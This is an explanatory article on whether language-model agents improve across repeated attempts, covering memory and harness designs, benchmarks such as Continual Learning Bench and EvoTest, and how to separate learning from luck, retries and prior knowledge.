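# Whether language-model agents accumulate strategic skill across repeated attempts

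## What would it mean for an agent to learn from its own attempts?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent runs that program in a loop. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as text, which the model uses to propose the next action. People use agents to write software, query databases and play games, and much of that work repeats. One agent may fix a dozen bugs in the same code, or play a hundred hands of cards against the same opponents. A person would usually get better with this much practice. Researchers don't yet know whether agents do. A harder question is whether agents that improve are planning better or only have more facts available.

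### How an agent runs

The model at the centre of an agent stays fixed while it works. Training sets its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what text it produces, and ordinary use leaves them exactly as they were. For this reason van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, treat the model as a plain mathematical function:

f(p) → a

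Here p is the prompt, meaning all the text given to the model, and a is the model's answer. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so if the second answer should take account of the first, the second prompt has to include the first answer. A chatbot can follow a conversation only because software resends the earlier turns each time, without showing the user.

In an agent, that software is called the harness. It assembles the prompt, reads the model's output, runs whatever tool the output specifies (a search, a piece of code, a move in a game), adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats these steps until the task is over.

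A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, and its length is limited. In the standard design, computation grows with the square of that length. Performance can also drop sharply as the context gets longer, even within the limit, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026). When a run is about to exceed the limit, the harness may compact the context by replacing older text with a shorter summary. The model then loses access to anything the summary leaves out, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

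One run of a task from start to finish is an episode, and the full record of its actions and results is a trajectory.

### One agent, two hands of poker

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for learning across episodes. In one test, an agent plays 120 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two private cards and bets in several rounds as shared cards are revealed. Both players start every hand with 1,000 chips, so each hand is a separate episode. The opponent is a simple program with fixed rules. For the first twenty hands it plays as a "calling station", which calls every bet and never bluffs or folds.

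Suppose the agent bets the size of the pot in the first hand and the opponent calls. The agent bets big again on the last round, and the opponent calls again. The context now holds some evidence about this opponent, which the model could use if the hand continued. But the hand ends, and the harness builds the next prompt from only the rules and the new cards. The model's weights have not changed either, so the agent starts the next hand knowing nothing about the opponent. The trajectory of the first hand may be in a log file, but it does not affect play unless the harness includes it in a later prompt.

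The agent no longer remembers the two calls, what it inferred from them, or any plan based on that inference. It still has everything it learned in training, which includes a good deal about poker and very likely the term "calling station."

An agent that runs this way is stateless. Asawa and colleagues write its choice in episode t as π(x_t), a function of only the current hand x_t. A stateful agent's choice is π(x_t, H_{t−1}), where H_{t−1} is the history of earlier hands and their results. By definition, a stateless agent cannot improve over a sequence of hands. If it wins more in the second half of the run, it had better cards or an easier opponent. Statelessness depends on how the agent is run, not on the model. The researchers run the same system both ways on the same episodes, and only the history differs.

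They also give an example of the difference they are looking for. By the third hand, an agent that can see the first two hands raises by 90 chips into a pot of 30 because this opponent will call, while an agent that can't see them makes a smaller default bet. The example illustrates what learning would look like and doesn't report measured behavior.

By default, an agent starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, but operators can change this. Some products now include memory features, such as the stored files that Anthropic describes in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

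### Four places to keep experience

For the first hand to affect the second, something has to be different when the second begins. The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, express this in one line:

(θ_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(θ_n, s_n, e_n)

Here θ is the weights, s is everything the agent retains outside the weights, e is the new experience, and U is the update procedure. If the weights are frozen, only s can change.

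Researchers divide s in different ways. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, separates the model from the harness and the context. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* divides s into five components, with tools and memory banks as separate entries. Dividing s into four places is enough to trace what an agent carries from one episode to the next and who has to act for that to happen. In the table, the operator is the person or firm that runs the agent, and the developer is the company that trains the model.

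| Place | Who updates it | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | The agent, simply by acting; the harness, when it compacts | Until compaction drops it or the harness clears the context, by default at the end of the episode |
| Stored text | The agent, by writing notes, or memory software that the operator has set up | Across episodes, until someone edits or deletes it |
| The harness's code and prompts | Usually the operator or developer; in some research systems, the agent itself | Until the next revision, for every run that uses that harness |
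| Weights | The developer, by training | Until further training, for everyone who uses that version of the model |

The context is the quickest of the four. If the harness plays all the poker hands in one unbroken conversation, the earlier hands stay visible and the agent is stateful without a separate memory system. This is usually called in-context learning, in which the model uses examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The context keeps the detail, but it is fragile, and the agent can lose more than evidence about opponents. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists open files, partial plans and working hypotheses among the things that vanish when the context resets or a process stops, unless the harness has saved them externally.

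Stored text remains available after the reset. After the second hand, the agent might write: "Opponent called every large bet. Bet big with strong hands, do not bluff." This note is a reflection, meaning text in which the model records what happened in an attempt and what to do next time. The software that stores reflections and shows them to the model later is a memory scaffold. Writing the note is easy, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* identifies four further conditions, each depending on the one before: the note has to remain stored, the scaffold has to find it, the model has to use it, and using it has to help. A stored note can fail the second condition if newer entries rank above it in the search.

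*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that the model reading stored notes stays frozen from session to session, so any ability the agent has gained depends on having the right notes in its context. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) extends this objection with a thought experiment in which a model trained on text with no linear algebra is given linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject, because each sentence explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of another and the model's weights don't change as it reads. One reply in the discussion of the essay is that the model can write explanations for its own later use, in terms it already handles well, and build on those. Byrnes concedes that nobody has run the experiment.

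The objection mostly doesn't apply to the poker note. The model already learned the idea of an opponent who never folds during training, so the note only has to refer to it. The objection might apply to a plan that depends on a new concept.

The third place, the harness, is easy to overlook. An operator who notices that the agent never adapts could write a tool that counts how often each opponent folds and prints the count at the top of every hand. The agent would then play differently, even though the model is unchanged and the agent has written no notes. *Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) automates such revisions. After each batch of feedback, one module proposes a changed harness, and another accepts it only if it does better on the current task, produces valid output, and breaks no more than a set number of cases that the old harness got right.

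They tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a small frozen model. Average success was 47.1% with an unchanging harness. It rose to 63.0% when the second module ignored breakages and to 61.7% when it allowed none among its sample of past cases. But the permissive version's performance on earlier types of chore fell by 10.9% on average from its best level, against 2.6% for the strict one. So an agent can forget as well as learn without any change to its weights. It is less clear how much rewriting the harness adds, since a rival method that manages only stored memories reached 60.7%, and a gap of two points is too small to mean much with 134 test episodes.

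The line between stored text and the harness is not sharp, and Kang and colleagues and the CLE Team both count memories as part of the harness. The distinction is still useful because a note can affect only the episodes where it enters the context, while the harness's code and standing prompts are used in every episode.

Lessons take longest to reach an agent's weights, but they also last longest there. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual cycle with an imaginary coding assistant. The developer trains the assistant, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it. After people have used it for months, the developer collects their feedback and trains a second version. In this cycle, an agent's poker hands would change its weights only if the developer chose to include them in the next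 round of training. Once a lesson is in the weights, the agent can use it without retrieving it, and the lesson may apply well beyond the case it came from. But it is hard to find again or remove, and training on new material can damage older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that brains have no hard boundary between what a person picked up in the last minute and what they learned over years. Language models have such a boundary between the context and the weights. Stored text and harness revisions let an agent keep what it learned after a context ends, without changing the weights.

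### Strategic skill and knowledge of facts

Strategic skill is the ability to choose actions for their later effects, including their effects on what others do. Knowing facts about an environment often helps, but it is not the same as skill. For example, an agent may know that the first poker opponent never folds, and still need strategic skill to work out what follows from that. Bluffing is worthless against this opponent, because a bluff wins only by making the other side fold. A strong hand is worth betting heavily early, because each call increases the pot and makes room for a larger bet in the next round.

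A change of opponent shows the difference between an agent that has learned a rule and one that has become a better strategist. At hand 21, a loose, aggressive program replaces the calling station, and at hand 61, it is replaced by one that folds most hands unless its cards are strong. Against this last opponent, the same reasoning leads to nearly opposite play, which is to bet often with weak cards and treat a call as a sign of a strong hand. An agent that carries forward only the rule "bet big with strong hands, do not bluff" could do worse here than an agent with no notes. A better strategist would need some hands to learn how the new program plays, and would then adjust its strategy.

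The CLE Team make a similar distinction in their tests of office work. They list strategy (choosing approaches that work and avoiding recurring pitfalls) and domain knowledge (such as a profession's rules and conventions) as separate kinds of knowledge that an agent can reuse. Their definition of strategy is broader, since it need not involve anyone else's reactions.

A rising score does not by itself show whether an agent's planning has improved or its knowledge has grown. If the agent wins more over the first twenty hands, it may be planning better, or it may be planning as well as before with one more fact to go on. The second explanation requires fewer assumptions. In another test from Asawa and colleagues, an agent answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database and saves effort mainly by remembering facts, such as which column marks a verified purchase. This is useful learning,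 but it is weak evidence of better planning. Improvement that carried over to a new opponent or a new game would be stronger evidence.

### Why the question matters

In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research group Epoch AI counts improvement through repeated attempts among the biggest open questions about what AI can do, with large consequences for the economy and for safety. One safety concern is that developers evaluate a model before release, but an agent that keeps learning afterwards will differ somewhat from the one they evaluated. Another concerns plans that nobody has carried out before. An agent cannot copy such a plan from its training data, so some argue that it would have to work up to it through gradually larger trials, starting small. Others reply that agents forget between trials, so each trial would start from the same point as the first.

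## How can learning be told apart from luck, retries and prior knowledge?

An agent that fails at a task nine times and succeeds on the tenth may have learned from its failures, or it may just have had ten chances. Suppose it has a 0.2 chance of success on every attempt and remembers nothing between attempts. All ten attempts fail with probability 0.8^10, about 0.11, so the chance of at least one success is

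1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The agent's tenth attempt is no better than its first. The agent appears to improve only if a task counts as solved once any attempt succeeds.

### Retries without learning

An agent's best score so far tends to rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. If every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely on each attempt, the average score stays at 50 however many attempts the agent makes. But the best score so far averages 50 after one attempt, 67 after two and 91 after ten (100n/(n + 1) after n attempts). A chart of the best score so far climbs quickly and then levels off, like a learning curve, while a chart of the average score per attempt stays flat. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which uses text games with invented rules, tested the model Kimi K3 with its memory wiped after every game. Its best scores averaged 54.7 and its scores overall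 averaged 31.9, but its late games were only 0.3 points better than its early ones.

Retries help real agents a lot too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems and carried nothing over between runs. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A memory scaffold that gets five attempts therefore has to beat 52.9%.

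The retry formula predicts about 88% for that agent (1 − 0.656^5), which is too high because the formula treats all the problems as equally hard. The agent also solved 15.5% of the problems five times out of five, compared with the 0.5% the formula predicts. So some problems are easy for this agent and others are nearly hopeless, and more attempts help little with either group.

Unequal difficulty can also hide learning. An agent without memory might have a 60% chance of solving each task in one half of its set and no chance on the rest. It would succeed on 30% of first attempts. If it then retried only the tasks it failed, it would succeed on only 17% of second attempts, because most of the remaining tasks are impossible for it. It would seem to get worse with practice, and an agent that learned a little might seem not to improve. A fair test compares an agent's retries with memoryless attempts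 at the same failed tasks.

Researchers have not always compared agents with plain retries. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) tested simple baselines, including plain retries, on 164 short programming problems. The baselines matched or beat more elaborate agents at lower cost. One of those agents was Reflexion, in which the model writes a reflection on its failure before trying again. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) reports success on the first attempt separately from success within four attempts, and lists Reflexion only under the latter, since its reflections help with retries of the same task and not with new tasks.

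Systems that search for a single best answer need a similar control. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a program that repeatedly asks a model to improve on its earlier solutions, with drawing independent solutions from a model and keeping the best. With a $20 budget for each method, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A simple method that showed the model some of its earlier solutions did so on six, so past attempts may still help somewhat. They also had search methods design agents and choose the best one from a few noisy test scores. The chosen agents did worse when tested again because their high scores were partly due to luck.

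### Gain

Average scores per attempt deal with the retry problem, but they can rise for other reasons, such as easier episodes later in the run. Asawa and colleagues handle this by comparing the agent's stateful and stateless runs. The gain in episode t is

g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless)

where r is the reward, the task's own score for that episode. The same model faces the same episode in both runs, so the difficulty of the episode and the model's general ability affect both terms and largely cancel.

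To compare tasks with different scales, they divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

For example, suppose an agent averages 4 points out of a possible 10 without its history and 5.5 with it. Its normalised gain is 1.5/6, or 0.25, so its history gave it a quarter of the possible improvement. Another agent that averages 7 either way has a higher score but a gain of zero. Gain is negative if the history makes the agent worse.

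### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues built their benchmark, published in June 2026, around this measure. They admit a task only if an agent starts well below the maximum because it lacks knowledge that general training doesn't supply. The episodes must also share some hidden structure, and early episodes must provide feedback or other evidence that helps with later ones. Stringing together problems from an existing test would not work. In a talk on the benchmark, Asawa gives the example of a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem does little to help with the second. Two or three experts in each field also checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable.

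The table shows the six tasks. The last column gives the normalised gain, calculated from the published task scores, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. This system had the highest overall gain.

| Task | Episodes | What the agent can learn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and price effects across three shops | 71% |
| Querying a database | 40 | Where and how the data is stored | 25% |
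| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two codebases | 19 | Where the main code is and how to test it | 23% |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival across studies | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 | How each opponent plays | 3% |

The average gain is 25.4%, or about 16% without the sales task. Most of this gain seems to come from accumulated information rather than better planning. In the sales task, the agent sees only one shop's figures for the past year, so an agent that keeps earlier figures has more data. In the radio task, an agent that can't recall earlier scans can't detect a channel that is currently silent. In poker, the only task with an opponent, the gain is too small to distinguish from zero.

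The researchers tested twelve combinations of model and memory. "Full history" leaves earlier episodes in the context unless they overflow it. With a notepad, the model maintains its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each episode. Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding harnesses that compact long contexts. These are the results for the two models that the researchers paired with several kinds of memory:

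| Model | Memory | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% (one run) | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
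| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is clearly true of ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. In the radio task, ACE gained almost nothing over 90 scans. The notepads also did worse than full history, at similar or slightly lower cost. Mem0, however, gained as much as full history, though its average reward was lower.

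A high gain can also come from a poor starting point. In the survival task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest reward. Its total score rose from about −1.6 when stateless (run without its history), which is worse than reporting each study's average, to −0.8 with its history. In the full-history setup, the same model scored about 0.6 even when stateless. Asawa therefore recommends looking at gain, reward and cost together.

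In late November 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems and no newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. But other researchers have since tried new memory systems on the six tasks. In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) suspected that the problem with existing systems was the quality of what they stored. They removed stored claims one at a time on three of the tasks and found that between 12% and 33% of the claims, depending on the system and task, made later performance worse.

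Their own system stores a claim immediately if the agent observed it directly, such as which column holds the price of an order. It holds back a generalisation until enough later episodes support it. This system had the highest overall score with each of the four models they tried, including GPT-5.4, ahead of full history, Mem0 and ACE. The earlier result therefore seems specific to particular memory systems, since a more careful one can beat full history.

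### Stability and plasticity

Several of the tasks change partway through. The database has a migration after question 20, for instance, and the poker opponent is replaced several times. Asawa and colleagues call each stretch between changes a variant, and they split normalised gain into two parts. Stability is the part from the first episode of each variant, when the agent has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the part from all the other episodes, when it has already had some feedback on the current variant. Each part is

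share of episodes × (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward in those episodes) / (maximum reward − overall mean stateless reward)

and the two add up to the normalised gain.

Suppose the invented agent that averages 4 without its history and 5.5 with it faces two variants of five episodes each. When stateless, it always scores 4. With its history, it scores 4 in the first episode, when it has no history yet, 3 in the sixth, when the second variant begins, and 6 in the other eight. Stability is 0.2 × (3.5 − 4)/6, about −0.02, and plasticity is 0.8 × (6 − 4)/6, about 0.27. The agent adapts well within each variant, but what it learned in the first lowers its score at the start of the second.

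Full history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity in the benchmark, and the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the most stability. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same variant. One agent in the sales task revised its forecasts too easily. After a score of 0.945, it concluded that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame and forecast no growth for five years. When the next score was 0.936, it switched to forecasting growth of about 16% a year.

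Stability is more directly relevant to strategic skill than plasticity is, because it covers the first episode against each new opponent. It is also harder to measure, because a task that changes once has only one first episode that follows earlier experience. Estimates of stability are therefore based on much less data than estimates of plasticity.

### What gain does not remove

Subtracting the stateless score removes the effect of prior knowledge only if that knowledge helps equally in both runs, and often it won't. In poker, for example, an agent may only learn from a few hands which familiar type of opponent it faces. Its score then really improves, but it may not have worked out anything new. Li and colleagues raise the same problem about tests built on familiar tasks, which is why they invented their own rules.

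Changing the names in a known game is not enough to rule out prior knowledge. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a number game based on a magic square, a grid in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. The models played about as well as before, and their written reasoning showed that they often recognised the game from its rules.

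Differences in difficulty between episodes affect gain less, because both runs include the same episodes, but they matter a great deal when a paper reports only a learning curve. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, examined the usual order of tasks in popular web-browsing tests. In two of the three task sets they plotted, the success rate of an agent with no memory started at about 75% and fell below 40% after the first 150 tasks, only because the tasks got harder.

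Episode order is a separate problem, because it changes what a stateful agent learns. Ye and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, a memory scaffold that writes lessons from both successes and failures. In the usual easy-to-hard order, it raised success on WebArena, a set of 812 browsing tasks, by 1.5 percentage points. When they shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse than with no memory.

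One accident in their runs suggests how this can happen. When a map page failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. Some of those estimates passed as correct, so the agent saved the formula as a lesson. The earlier it saved this lesson, the more often it used the formula on later tasks.

Other experiments find that task order affects results. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the training tasks for two memory scaffolds, froze the resulting memories and gave each the same final test. The scores depended on the training order. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that its memory system scored about four points higher when similar tasks came one after another than when tasks came in random order. In repeated runs on simulated household chores, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes more of the variation to task order than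 to randomness in the model's output.

Asawa and colleagues reduce this problem by running each system five times, mostly with the episodes shuffled within each variant. But the variants still come in blocks, with all the bugs from one codebase before any from the other. An agent might gain less if tasks from different variants were mixed together.

Small samples make all of these effects harder to detect. The 1.5-point improvement that Ye and colleagues found in the usual order came from three runs, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 23% of the time if memory had no effect. On one group of 48 tasks, the best and worst runs of the same memory agent differed by more than 10 points. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of their 24 comparisons, because small chance differences early in a run change what the agent stores and therefore what it does later.

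Continual Learning Bench probably reports margins of error that are too narrow, because it ran each system five times with history but only once without it. A stateless agent's results don't depend on the order of episodes, but they still vary by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that success rates varied across identical runs by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the model's randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. If stateless runs vary as much as stateful ones, the true margin on a gain is about 2.4 times the published one. With margins that wide, the difference between full history and the notepad for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would no longer be clear, but the large gains on the radio task still would be.

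More runs can average out luck in a score, but they don't remove the effect of a chance result that an agent has recorded in its memory. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) set up 256 simulated jobs, each with two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In the key condition, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model, given both the lesson and the full record of past runs, then chose a tool.

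Across eleven models, a fresh session given the lesson picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent. Six models clearly showed the effect, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, any effect was below ten percentage points.

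## Does reflecting on a failure improve the next attempt?

Plain retrying gives an agent more chances at a task, and reflection is meant to make each attempt better than the last. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version of this idea, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

### The Reflexion loop

In Reflexion, an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes feedback for the next attempt. The same language model can fill all three roles with different prompts, though a fixed rule or a set of tests can serve as the evaluator instead.

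1. The actor attempts the task, which produces a trajectory.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory.
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The harness stores this reflection, resets the task and puts the stored reflections into the actor's next prompt.

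The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The memory holds only the last one to three reflections.

In one published example from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1, picks up the mug, walks to desk 2, and tries to switch on the lamp there. In its reflection, the agent attributes the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes straight to desk 1, again picks up the mug first, then turns on the lamp and succeeds. The diagnosis was therefore wrong, or at least irrelevant. The agent benefited from knowing where the lamp was, which was still true because the room had not changed.

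These are the main results, with the signal that told the agent it had failed:

| Task | Failure signal | Without reflection | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 chores | A rule that detects repeated actions or more than 30 actions | About 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, questions answered from Wikipedia (GPT-4) | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, short Python problems (GPT-4) | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80.1% | 91.0% |
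| MBPP, more Python problems (GPT-4) | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80.1% | 77.1% |

The ALFWorld result is better controlled than many later ones because the comparison agent also reset and tried again whenever the rule detected a failure. That agent stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the reflecting agent kept improving over twelve. On HumanEval, however, *AI Agents That Matter* reports that simple baselines such as plain retries did as well as Reflexion. Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful.

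### Self-correction without outside feedback

MBPP is the only row in the table where reflection made the score worse. Reflection can lower the score when a correct program fails the model's own tests, because the agent then revises it. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed those tests were correct. Shinn and colleagues point instead to wrong programs that passed the tests, which made up 16% of passing programs on MBPP and 1.4% on HumanEval. But accepting a program that was already wrong can't push the score below the baseline.

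A smaller experiment removed the tests and the written reflection in turn. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% with neither and 68% with both. It solved 52% with reflection alone and 60% with tests alone, so neither part helped on its own. The 52% and 68% results each differ from the 60% baseline by only four problems.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined intrinsic self-correction as revising an answer without outside feedback. They argued that earlier successes had depended on the answer key. In those experiments, the harness stopped the revision once an answer matched the correct one, so revising could fix a wrong answer but could not spoil a correct one.

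On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this procedure raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have raised it to about 88%, because each question has five options and two guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the errors. When Huang and colleagues removed the answer key, one round of self-correction cut the score to 38.1%. GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds.

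The objection applies fully to Reflexion's HotpotQA result, which used the answer key. It applies less to HumanEval, where the model wrote its own tests but running them still produced new information.

### Whether the objection holds for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, might be expected to check themselves better. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models, on three kinds of question. Revision without feedback lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The net effect follows a simple formula, in which A is the accuracy of the first answers:

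change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right at first. Revision corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) and made 31 of its right answers wrong (2.5%). The model ended with four fewer right answers, even though its recovery rate was about eleven times its harm rate. Because it started with about twelve times as many right answers as wrong ones, its recovery rate had to be more than twelve times its harm rate for revision to raise the score. A length limit cut off about half of this model's working, which may have affected both rates. On the harder cause-and-effect questions, the same model gained 7.3 points.

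Whether a model can check its answer also matters. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on SAT, a logic task in which they must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction raised Mistral Large's score from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and it spoiled at most 2.1% of any model's answers. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%, a net gain too small to distinguish from chance.

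Another test used Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue that has to lead a partner to some words and away from others. This is closer to strategy, because a good clue depends on how the partner will interpret it. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 1.89 to 2.07 points when it reconsidered its clues. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

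The 2023 objection is therefore too broad. Current models can correct themselves without feedback, but much less reliably when they can't verify the answer.

Reasoning models also reflect before they give a final answer, but most of that reflection doesn't change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of reflections across eight models working on mathematics confirmed the answer the model already had, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

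However, the written text may understate how much the models correct. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted errors into the models' working on GSM8K problems. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer with the error still in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Unwritten corrections help the current answer but not the next attempt, because they leave no lesson to store.

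### Knowing that an attempt failed and knowing why

Even when a model is clearly told that it failed, its reflection may not be useful. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3, to invent trick questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. Each model then had to explain why particular questions had failed, write advice for itself and try again.

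The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after a second attempt, but a second attempt with the same 23% chance of success would bring the total to about 41% without any learning. Among the second attempts that failed, 85% broke the same kind of rule as before, compared with the 75% expected if the types of failure were random. A bare instruction to retry did as well as two of the three styles of reflection, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. Other language models did the grading, and they agreed only moderately with human graders.

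Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%. In failed runs, the model often repeated an earlier draft word for word. The strongest models can evidently act on a correct diagnosis when the task is this simple, so the harder step for them is probably working out what went wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also identifies the quality of feedback as the main bottleneck, and adds that a model's own critique can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

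### EvoTest: fifty episodes of the same game

Most of these experiments allow only a few attempts. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, built a longer test called J-TTL, in which an agent plays the same text adventure for 50 consecutive episodes. The agent types commands such as "unlock door with key" and earns points for progress. Each episode allows up to 110 commands, and the game always restarts from exactly the same state. The overall score is the agent's average over all episodes as a share of the maximum:

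score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₅₀) / (50 × maximum score)

where R is the score in one episode.

Their own system, EvoTest, changes more than Reflexion does. An actor plays an episode with a fixed configuration. A second model, the evolver, then reads the whole transcript and proposes new configurations. It can rewrite the actor's prompt, record which commands earned points, adjust settings such as the randomness of the actor's output, and rewrite the code that summarises progress and consults the memory.

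The harness chooses between the old configuration and the new ones by picking the highest value of

average score so far + β√(log N / (1 + n))

where n is the number of episodes already played with that configuration, N is the total number of trials and β sets how much the system favours untested options. A new configuration gets a bonus for being untried. If it then does badly, its average drops and the system can return to the old one.

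The table compares EvoTest with some of the alternatives. The actor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, except in the online training row, which used Qwen3 32B. The online training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

| Method | Detective | Library | Average of the other four games | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
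| No learning | 21% | 15% | 7% | 11% |
| Past transcripts in context | 25% | 18% | 8% | 13% |
| Online training (GRPO) | 55% | 38% | 21% | 30% |
| Reflexion | 58% | 41% | 23% | 32% |
| EvoPrompt, which evolves only the prompt | 65% | 48% | 23% | 34% |
| EvoTest | 94% | 77% | 28% | 47% |

Reflexion nearly tripled the score of an agent that didn't learn, and EvoTest scored about 47% higher than Reflexion in relative terms. EvoTest also beat online training by 57%, partly because its actor was stronger. When both systems used Qwen3 32B on only three games, EvoTest scored 40% and online training scored 31%.

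Past transcripts added almost nothing, whereas in Continual Learning Bench, full history was among the best methods. One possible reason for the difference is that long game transcripts overflow the context, and the harness then drops the oldest. Learn2Play Bench also compares reflection with raw records.

EvoTest was the only method to win any games, and most of its lead comes from the two it won, Detective and Library. On the other four games it averaged 28%, against 23% for Reflexion. The published scores have no margins of error.

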